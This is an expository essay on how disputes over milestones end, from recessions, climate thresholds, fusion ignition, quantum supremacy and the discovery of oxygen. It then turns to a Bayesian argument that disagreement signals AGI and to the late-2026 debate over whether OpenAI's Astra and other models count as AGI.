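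Part of this dispute was factual, since Summit could not have needed both 10,000 years and two and a half days. But even two and a half days is about a thousand times as long as 200 seconds. If a large gain in speed is enough for supremacy, Google had achieved it even by IBM's estimate. IBM relied on Preskill's stricter wording, which referred to tasks that classical computers can't do at all. IBM's method would also have run out of storage quickly, since each additional qubit doubles the amount needed, and 55 qubits would have needed 288 petabytes.

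IBM never ran its calculation, but others found better methods. In work published in 2022, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences performed a version of the task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. In 2023 Google's own researchers estimated that Frontier, a newer supercomputer, could do the 2019 task in about six seconds. In 2024 another Chinese group, using 1,432 graphics processors, reported beating Sycamore's speed in an actual run.

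It is hard to say whether Google reached the milestone in 2019, because that depends on which classical methods count. Sycamore was ahead of every method that anyone had demonstrated at the time, so by that standard Google reached the milestone and later lost its lead. But some of the later classical gains came from better algorithms rather than faster machines, and those algorithms would have worked in 2019 if somebody had thought of them. If every possible method counts, Google may never have reached the milestone. No experiment on the chip can settle which standard is right, and the second is very hard to meet because nobody can prove that a faster classical algorithm doesn't exist.

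Researchers have repeated the pattern with more powerful machines, increasingly using the term "quantum advantage", which some people reserve for useful tasks. In December 2024 Google announced that its Willow chip had done in under five minutes a calculation that would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. In March 2025 the company D-Wave claimed to have beaten classical computers at simulating magnetic materials, and two groups of physicists quickly produced classical methods for parts of the problem. In October 2025 Google described a calculation that ran 13,000 times faster on Willow than on the Frontier supercomputer. Unlike in 2019, another quantum computer could check the answer.

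That November, IBM predicted that the wider community would confirm the first cases of quantum advantage by the end of 2026. It and several partners also opened a public tracker where people can submit claims and try to defeat them. The deadline has not yet passed. Even if the community accepts a case, the tracker has no body like the NBER's committee to decide when a challenge has come too late.

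### Why oxygen has no date of discovery

The dispute over Sycamore is partly about whether one can date an event by what people learned afterwards. Historians of science face the same problem with events from centuries ago, as Thomas Kuhn showed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) using the discovery of oxygen.

The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele probably prepared oxygen first, but he published only after others had announced it. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas from heated mercury oxide and took it for nitrous oxide. The next year he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual, a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off. In Paris, Antoine Lavoisier thought in 1775 that the gas was pure air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main components of the atmosphere.

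Whether Priestley discovered oxygen in 1774 depends on what counts as discovery. He had the gas in his flask, but his sample was impure, and Kuhn points out that anyone who had ever bottled air had held impure oxygen. If the discoverer must also know what the gas is, Priestley never qualified, because he went on believing in phlogiston. Lavoisier has a better claim, but he thought that oxygen was the principle of acidity and that the gas formed only when this principle combined with caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Chemists gave up the first idea after 1810 and the second only in the 1860s, yet few people would say that oxygen remained undiscovered until then.

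Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing involves recognising both that something exists and what it is, and that this takes time. Nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774, and chemists had done so by 1777 or soon after, but any exact date in between would be arbitrary. More evidence would not help fix the date, since historians already know roughly what each chemist did and thought.

Kuhn made an exception for discoveries that a theory had predicted, such as radio waves or the elements that filled gaps in the periodic table. In those cases, scientists knew what they were looking for and could usually say when they had found it. Ignition at Livermore was such a case. Prediction doesn't always settle the matter, though. Physicists had predicted the heliopause long before Voyager 1 reached it, but they had expected its signs to appear together, and they didn't.

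### What separated the disputes that ended

| Dispute | Criterion beforehand | Judge | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recession, 2022 | Two rival ones | NBER committee | Earlier output, in figures that BEA revises | Over; no recession declared |
| 1.5 °C of warming | Number agreed, measure not | None with formal authority | Average for 1850 to 1900 | Open; probably not reached |
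| Fusion ignition | Target gain above 1, since 1997 | Department of Energy and the laboratory | Laser energy in the same shot | Over after 16 months |
| Quantum supremacy | No exact threshold | None | Best classical method, which keeps improving | 2019 lead lost; newer claims open |
| Discovery of oxygen | None | None | None | Agreed that it happened, but not when |

A fixed criterion did the most to end the dispute over ignition. Physicists did not have to agree on a definition, because one had been on record for 25 years and a gain of 1.5 clearly met it. The two-quarter rule for recessions was just as exact but much less effective, because it measured only one part of what economists mean by a recession and because the 2022 result was so close to zero that a revision could reverse it.

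The recession dispute ended because most people with a professional interest in the question accepted the NBER as the judge. Its committee applies a vague definition by judgement, but it had a long record and had never had to take back a date. A new panel using the same definition would not have that record. The WMO and the IPCC have some of the same authority on climate, which may be why 2024 caused less confusion than Betts had feared.

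Google's claim suffered most from the lack of a stable comparison, because the best classical algorithm can keep improving for decades after a quantum chip has run. The laser energy used in a fusion shot is fixed once the shot is over. The average temperature for 1850 to 1900 is less stable than the laser energy but more stable than the best algorithm. Researchers can revise their estimate of it, but not by enough to make a year at 1.55 °C above it ordinary.

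Economists and climate scientists are also willing to date an event afterwards. People can often agree that something has happened while the question of when remains open, as with the discovery of oxygen, which no chemist today doubts. Waiting also lets better data arrive before anyone has to rule, as it did for the GDP of 2022. The harm from waiting depends on what people need the answer for. A historian can easily wait a year for the NBER, but a worker who loses a job in the meantime may need help before the committee has ruled. A government that waits for a 20-year average could learn that the world has passed 1.5 °C a decade after it happened, when it is too late to respond.

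These five cases suggest that a dispute can end without all four conditions. The dispute over ignition had no standing committee, and the one over a recession in 2022 had no single agreed criterion. The dispute over Sycamore had neither, and its standard of comparison also changed. Five cases that differ in so many other ways cannot show how much each condition matters.

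## Is disagreement itself evidence that the event has happened?

An outsider who can't follow the arguments in a dispute may still learn something from the fact that people disagree. Few newspaper readers in 2013 could judge a measurement of plasma density, but they might reasonably have guessed from the dispute alone that Voyager 1 was near some kind of boundary. The LessWrong post *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* applies this reasoning to AGI, arguing that AI must be very close to it because people disagree so widely about whether it has been achieved. In the comments, the author also gives a formula for the probability that AGI already exists. Disagreement is much better evidence that AGI is near than that it already exists.

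### The formula

Let *P* be the probability you would give that a milestone has been reached before you learn that people disagree about it. The author then compares how likely such contention would be in each case:

*V* = (chance of contention if not reached) ÷ (chance of contention if reached)

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability as

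1 / (1 + *V*(1 − *P*)/*P*)

A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. If contention is ten times as likely once the milestone has been reached, *V* is 0.1 and the odds become 10 to 4, or 71 percent. If contention is only twice as likely, *V* is 0.5 and the odds become 2 to 4, or 33 percent. If contention is equally likely either way, *V* is 1 and the probability stays at 20 percent.

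| Probability beforehand | *V* = 0.1 | *V* = 0.5 | *V* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

The author mistakenly wrote that the result "monotonically decreases with the prior", where the prior is *P*. In each column, a higher starting probability gives a higher final one.

Choosing a value for *V* is harder. The author assumed that it is far below 1 for AGI but didn't estimate it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that people would be arguing if AGI had been reached. Then *V* is 0.1 only if there is a 9 percent chance that they would be arguing if it hadn't. That seems far too low when chatbots hold fluent conversations and companies have invested huge sums in AGI. If the chance of arguing without AGI is instead 60 percent, *V* is 0.67, and the disagreement raises a starting probability of 20 percent that AGI has been reached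 to only 27 percent.

People can disagree about whether an event has happened when it hasn't. In 2022, Americans argued over whether the economy was in a recession, but the NBER never declared one. Reports that Voyager 1 had crossed the boundary began about nine years before it did.

### Before the event or after it?

In the threshold model, where people's standards for AGI follow a bell curve around 100, 16 percent of people say that AGI exists when AI is at level 90, and 84 percent say so when it is at level 110. Two people picked at random have the same 27 percent chance of disagreeing at both levels, so someone who knows only how much people disagree can't tell whether AI is above or below the average standard.

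We can also use the model to calculate *V* instead of guessing it. Suppose the milestone is reached at level 100, and there is contention whenever two people have at least a 27 percent chance of disagreeing, which is the case from 90 to 110. Imagine an outsider who thinks AI is equally likely to be at any level from 50 to 110. Only 10 of those 60 points lie above 100, so *P* is 17 percent. Contention is certain if AI has passed 100, and has a 20 percent chance (10 points out of 50) if it hasn't. *V* is therefore 0.2, and seeing contention raises the outsider's probability that AGI exists to 50 percent.

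A second outsider thinks AI is between 90 and 190, so starts out 90 percent sure that AGI exists. For this person, contention is certain if AI is below 100 but has only an 11 percent chance if AI is above 100. *V* is therefore 9, and seeing contention lowers the probability that AGI exists to 50 percent. This makes sense because anyone who believes AGI arrived long ago should be surprised that people still argue about it.

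The author treats *V* as a measure of how vague a term is, and expects vague terms to have a low *V* because they cause more argument when the event takes place. But they also cause more argument beforehand. If thresholds are three times as spread out, contention runs from level 70 to level 130. The first outsider must then allow a 60 percent chance of contention even if AI is below level 100, so *V* rises to 0.6 and the final probability is 25 percent instead of 50.

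The author also suggested, more tentatively, that the more contentious an event is, the more likely it is to have happened. The author said this might need further assumptions and, in a footnote, supposed that the distribution of interpretations has a single peak. The bell curve meets that assumption, but disagreement is greatest when AI is exactly at the average threshold and falls as AI moves past it.

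The argument works on one reading. It counts the event as having happened if something occurs within "some distance" of the average interpretation, but the distance is unspecified. If level 90 is close enough, then AGI has been reached whenever there is contention in the model. But this means only that AI has satisfied at least one person in six, and without those people there would have been no disagreement.

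The inference that AI is near the average threshold holds up better, but AI could be close in level and still take years to reach it. At level 90 and gaining 10 points a year, AI is a year away from the average threshold. If thresholds were three times as spread out and AI gained 2 points a year, people would disagree just as much when the average threshold was still 15 years away. Uneven abilities can also cause disagreement long before AI reaches the average threshold, because people start to disagree as soon as AI's strongest skill satisfies some of them.

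Errors could also change the answer if most people made them in the same direction. One commenter on the post thought that people keep finding reasons to play down what AI can do. If everyone underrated AI by 15 points, 16 percent would say yes when it was at level 105, past the average threshold, whereas if everyone overrated it by 15 points, 16 percent would say yes at level 75.

### Whose milestone?

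Another commenter defined AGI as involving AIs that build Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star to capture its energy. This commenter objected that other people's disagreement about AGI was no reason to expect Dyson spheres soon.

The author agreed. The dispute is about the average interpretation of the event, so what it implies for your interpretation depends on how close yours is to the average. The author added that nobody can raise their chance of getting a million dollars by deciding that some contentious event means getting a million dollars.

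In the model, this commenter might have a threshold of 200. The disagreement implies that AI is between 90 and 110, so it is at least 90 points short of Dyson spheres. Someone with a threshold of 85 can conclude from the same disagreement that AGI has arrived.

Some claims that AGI has arrived depend on interpretations of the term that most people don't share. In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved, while recent research papers said that it hadn't (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Later that year, the consultancy Forrester declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely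 Competent* that AGI was here because OpenAI's Astra model met a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Both claims may be true on their own terms, but readers would learn little from either about whether AI can run a company.

One reader proposed forecasting the first Dyson swarm instead of AGI, because it would be easier to define without controversy. Another wondered whether it was really easier to define, or only easier to see that it doesn't exist yet. The second reader has a point. If machines had built enough collectors to catch a tenth of the Sun's light, people might well start arguing about how much of a star a Dyson swarm has to cover.

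### Terms that people have always contested

One commenter mocked the argument by saying that the Second Coming, the return of Jesus to Earth, must be upon us because people disagree heavily about what it will look like. The author replied that the Second Coming is so vague that it "might as well have happened", and that some churches preach this.

Some Christians, known as full preterists, believe that the Second Coming took place in AD 70, when Roman legions destroyed Jerusalem and its temple. They rely on passages such as the one in which Jesus tells his disciples that some of them will not die before they see him coming in his kingdom. They believe he came in judgement on the city, not in the flesh. Robert Townley, a former Anglican minister in Liverpool, defended the idea in an 1845 book in which he called the Second Advent "A Past Event", but he later recanted. Partial preterists accept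 that many of the prophecies came true in the first century but still expect Jesus to return.

This dispute is very old. Opponents of full preterism cite the apostle Paul's condemnation of two men, Hymenaeus and Philetus, for teaching that the resurrection of the dead had already happened. When people have argued over a term on and off for many centuries, *V* is close to 1 for that term, and a current argument is no reason to think that anything has just changed.

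The joke doesn't quite fit the author's formula, which is about disagreement over whether the event has happened. People can disagree about what the Second Coming will look like and still agree that it hasn't happened. Full preterists, who believe it has, are a small minority, and some other Christians regard them as heretics. The author also noted that AI researchers and readers of forums like LessWrong generally give the Second Coming a much lower prior than AGI. If someone starts at one in a thousand, even a *V* of 0.1 raises the probability to only 1 percent.

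The author also defended the argument by saying that if the Lord floated down from heaven and gave a speech on Capitol Hill, many Christians would call him an impostor, so even a spectacular event would be contested. But an impostor could cause the same dispute without a Second Coming. As another commenter noted, the Gospels warn of false messiahs who perform great signs.

Some critics think AGI resembles a religious prophecy or a conspiracy theory more than a destination. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, called it "a dream, unmoored from reality". If they are right, disagreement may not be evidence of any fact. But the history of AGI, unlike that of the Second Coming, supports the LessWrong author. Disagreement over whether AGI had arrived stayed low for decades while AI was plainly far from the milestone, as it must if disagreement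 is to work as a signal.

### Hype and money

The recent rise in contention could have causes other than progress in AI. One reader of the post observed that travellers to New York argue about details because they know when they are leaving, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The reader suspected that people were paying more attention to AGI because of hype, in which case that attention would be poor evidence that AGI was near.

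The author answered that nobody has to know the date for the argument to begin. A few people announce that AI has met their interpretation of the milestone, and others reply that it must do more. This is plausible, but the argument would begin the same way if the first people to speak were mistaken or had something to sell.

In March 2025, Fortune reported that some academics regarded AI companies' claims about AGI as a way to get attention. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had made big investments and "they have to pay off". An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the finances of the people trying to build it. Neither source proves that any particular claim was insincere, but if they are even partly right, there would be some dispute about AGI whatever AI could do.

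A small amount of promotion could greatly increase disagreement. Suppose that an advertising campaign persuades 10 percent of people to say that AGI exists, regardless of the facts. When AI is at level 70 in the model, the chance that two people disagree would rise from 0.3 percent to 18 percent. Without the campaign, people would not disagree that much until AI reached level 87.

Claims that don't define their terms are especially likely to prolong an argument, because nobody can show that they are false. After OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

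Hype and progress are hard to separate because investors put in more money when the models improve. If investment collapsed for a few years while AI kept getting better, and people stopped arguing about AGI, then money would probably have been driving much of the dispute. For now, the opinions of people who gain nothing from either answer are better evidence of whether AGI has arrived than how much people argue about it.

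### What is left to learn for someone who can look?

The reader who suspected hype also asked what anyone gains by focusing on disagreement, since we already know that some people think AGI is near and others don't, and we can examine the AI systems themselves. This is a strong objection. For example, once Gurnett's group had measured the plasma around Voyager 1, they could learn nothing more about its density from the quarrel in the newspapers.

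Someone who has spent a month testing the latest models and puts the probability that AGI has been reached at 20 percent has already taken into account much of what people are arguing about. If they raised the figure because people disagree, they would be counting the same abilities twice. Only someone who hasn't examined the models, or can't judge what they see, should revise their estimate much.

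However, even someone who knows exactly what a model can do may not know what other people mean by "AGI". According to the LessWrong post, people set the meanings of words collectively, so whether AGI exists depends very little on any one person's interpretation. Other people's verdicts are evidence about where the average threshold lies. To estimate that threshold, it helps to know who said yes and about which system, not just how much people disagreed.

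### How many people say yes

The share of people who say the milestone has been reached is more informative than the amount of disagreement, because it shows which side is larger. A change in that share is even more informative.

| Share who say yes | Chance that two people disagree | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 30% | Rises from 32% to 42% | AI is approaching the average threshold |
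| Rises from 70% to 80% | Falls from 42% to 32% | AI has passed it and is moving on |
| Falls from 30% to 20% | Falls from 42% to 32% | People have stopped believing early claims |

In the second and third rows, disagreement falls by the same amount but for opposite reasons. The second row is better evidence that the milestone has been reached than a fierce, evenly balanced argument would be. If people without a stake gradually come to accept that the milestone has been reached and the dispute dies down, it probably has been reached on most interpretations.

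A change of this kind is evidence about AI only if the question has stayed the same. Musser describes how the meaning of "AGI" has shifted since the term left technical papers, and a higher average threshold would lower the share who say yes even if AI had not changed. Forecasts have the same problem. In *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, an article in The Atlantic, Wong (2026) compared what the heads of leading AI companies expected. Less than two years earlier, they had given fairly similar forecasts of AGI by the late 2020s. By February 2026 they no longer agreed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had remarked that AGI "kind of went whooshing by". Wong took the disagreement as a sign of how imprecise the idea is. It fits the view that definitions diverge near the event, but the executives could also have each changed their definition for reasons of their own.

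Surveys about whether AI is sentient show how far public opinion can be from a typical expert's view. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 20 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey said AI was already sentient, so two random respondents had a 32 percent chance of disagreeing about whether it was. By the LessWrong post's reasoning, sentient AI should have been close. But in a 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that AI already had subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 5 percent.

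The two surveys used different wording, so their figures don't contradict each other, and nobody has a test that could show who is right. The researchers also disagreed among themselves. Their average was about 12 percent, higher than the median because a minority gave much higher figures. The answer options also mattered. The 2023 question had no "not sure" option, but 38 percent chose that option when the same survey offered it in a question about whether AI could ever be sentient. The share who said that AI was already sentient had changed since 2021, but so had the wording of the question, and the survey's researchers advised caution about the comparison.

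The nearest equivalent for AGI is a 2024 Public First poll in which 28 percent of Americans said that an AI as smart as a human already existed. If people's thresholds followed a bell curve and everyone judged AI correctly, AI was then about 0.6 standard deviations below the average American's threshold. That is close, but many of those people may have been judging AI by its conversation, and the poll was about the models of 2024.

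## Has artificial general intelligence been reached?

In late 2026, the argument over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been reached was mostly about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Under most prominent definitions of AGI, the evidence available in early December doesn't show that Astra or any later model qualifies. A few definitions require breadth but not human-level skill, and AI systems met those years ago.

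### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on the day of Astra's release with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reported that the company thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Brockman was more careful in remarks quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), where he called it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He also guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra. He was blunter before the release, when he told Thompson (2026), in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that "we're there".

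A few days after OpenAI's president said that AGI had been reached, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, endorsed the claim. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

In November Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi, without using the term AGI, that AI had mostly not been as smart as the best scientists at the start of the year but now mostly was smarter. *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a report by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, notes that he gave no specific evidence. "Smarter" is also hard to check. In September Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, had objected to another OpenAI definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", asking which humans OpenAI meant, what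 they were doing and what tools they had.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His standard was whether Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. A system could fail to meet that standard and still be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI only in terms of economically valuable work.

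### Two scores on one test

OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 test, with a score of 99.9 percent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published that score the same day alongside another of 62.7 percent. The foundation defines AGI much as François Chollet does, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

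The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games. The foundation tried them on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Scores compare a player's efficiency with that baseline, so a typical person doesn't get 100 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

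Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software through which a model takes a test, and it controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record of the game when the record grows too long.

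OpenAI had found in July that the harness had a large effect on the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

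For Astra, memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning it did before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7 percent run.

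The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models. On it, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, a very large jump. Many reports instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9 percent Astra achieved on a different harness, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol had used the Standard one.

The higher score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone with severe amnesia and only written notes might also do badly at these games, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't reason. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

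TNW objects that a model plus extra software scored 99.9 percent, whereas OpenAI sells the model. But any developer can switch on the same memory features. Extra software built by Nvidia also took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. People who accept these results can still disagree about whether "AGI" should describe a model or a model together with its software.

ARC Prize doesn't treat either score as proof of AGI, and it took the same position when it launched the test. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. A system that quickly learns a small puzzle game may be unable to learn to run a clinic. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

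The foundation was wrong in one prediction, that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Wasteful exploration is therefore no longer a reason to deny that AI is generally intelligent, at least for games like these.

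ARC Prize designs each test around something that people find easy and current AI doesn't. A low score is therefore good evidence against AGI, but a high score shows only that AI has closed one known gap. The next test may be different, since the foundation is considering testing open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. Many people would do badly at those too, so a machine's failure would be weaker evidence that it hadn't reached the human level.

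### Jobs, skill levels and a list of tasks

OpenAI's charter bases its standard for AGI on work, so tests of professional tasks are the most relevant evidence. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for Astra, including 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. It scored 5.2 points higher than the original on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

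These results suggest that the models can do a good deal of office work, but not that they outperform people at most of it. However, TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly 80 Elo points worse than its predecessor on tasks weighted by economic value. In chess, which uses the same rating system, a player rated 80 points above an opponent should score about 61 percent against them. In *AI #197*, a newsletter issue from early December, Zvi Mowshowitz judged Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. That is one user's opinion, though he tries most new models.

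Small differences in a company's own figures also deserve little weight. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found five numbers had changed after publication. The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Some changes favoured Anthropic's models. One outside specialist said scores routinely shift in the final hours before a launch.

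The charter's standard is unstable. Rebecca Johnson points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The standard could also become harder to meet as AI improves. If AI makes translation nearly free, translation will make up a smaller share of the economy, and work that people still do better than AI will make up a larger share.

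Much valuable work is also physical. In November, Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), other users answered that the teenager had been learning for 17 years, and that self-driving taxis already carried passengers. Even so, a model that works only on a computer can't yet outperform people at driving, building or nursing.

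Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* covers only non-physical tasks. A "competent" system must match the median skilled adult at a wide range of these tasks, including planning and judging its own work, and an "expert" system must reach the 90th percentile. Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the DeepMind paper, even in its 2025 update, puts AI at the lowest level, "emerging". Krakauer (2026) reads the same paper in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* as crediting current systems only with "competent" narrow AI. The two readings may be compatible, because a model can match skilled adults at certain tasks while falling well short over the whole range.

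Todd was writing before Astra, and some of his evidence is now out of date. He listed web navigation and Pokémon among the tasks AI did worse than almost all humans. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, and Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Other items on his list are harder to dismiss, such as managing a project that takes more than a couple of days and learning from experience over more than about a week.

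In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They proposed a score based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from mental tests. The score covers ten abilities worth ten points each, so 100 represents the human level. GPT-5 scored 57, coming close to people on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but falling far below them on speed, memory, vision and hearing.

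The total can make a system seem closer to artificial general intelligence than it is. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for forming new memories would score 90, yet it would retain nothing from one day to the next. Todd strongly doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100 on every ability, and guessed that even 100 might not be enough, because some abilities are hard to test.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage named ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that an AI's intelligence is general. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing long, bug-free programs for people who can't program, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus pointed to this list when he answered Huang in September.

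Astra has done something close to the last of these. OpenAI said it used Astra to formalise a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But formalising one proof doesn't show that Astra could formalise any proof a mathematician might choose, and a different, more capable OpenAI model produced the solution. AGI Society notes that the combined abilities of several systems are not evidence that any one of them has all those abilities.

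| Definition | Criterion | Evidence | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | Astra: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown, probably not met | Comparisons with workers over whole jobs, including physical ones |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI | For "competent", equal to the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | "Emerging" in the 2025 update | Not met at that rating | A rating of newer models on an agreed list of tasks |
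| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Human level in all ten abilities | GPT-5: 57 out of 100 | Not met by GPT-5 | A score for newer models, especially on memory |
| Chollet's skill acquisition, as ARC Prize applies it | Able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Met for small games at most | Tests of learning in open-ended situations |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Success at eight out of ten | Progress on some tasks | Undecided | A trial of one system on all ten |

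### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks come from philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their main argument is that we should judge machines as we judge people. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that we accept far less evidence than language models have already provided.

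They also argue that critics ask too much. According to Erika Johnson, who summarised the argument for the university, they believe a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass humans. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, so neither can be a condition for general intelligence.

The four set out three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation, as Jones and Bergen's Turing test results suggest GPT-4.5 could. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several subjects. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They believe the best models had met the first two by February 2026, and that the third is unnecessary because so few people meet it.

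AI has since come closer to the third. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. According to Inc. Russia, the proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of successful independent checks, but mathematicians still had to make sense of it, and the institute that offers a prize for solving the problem had not yet accepted the proof.

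Researchers used AI to produce several other results that month, including a proposed approach to quantum gravity that physicists are still debating. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The proof is therefore excellent evidence that AI can contribute to a historic discovery, but weaker evidence that it can make one alone.

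Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. They based this on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he regards generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

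He also argues that predicting the next word should lead to general ability, because a model must learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar to do it well. The range of things people can ask it then becomes open-ended. He argues that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning, whereas people who lose their language after an injury can sometimes still do mathematics or play chess. Models can also use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

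Anyone who uses "general" only as the opposite of "narrow" should probably accept this argument. It doesn't show that the models of 2023 were as capable as people, and Agüera y Arcas doesn't claim that it does.

Chen and his colleagues make a stronger claim, and it met stronger objections. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy blog Daily Nous' post about their article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined an enormous look-up table with a good reply to every possible typed conversation. He argued that intelligence can't consist of behaviour, because the table would do everything an intelligent person could do through a keyboard without being intelligent. Nobody could build the table, which might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers that irrelevant to the principle.

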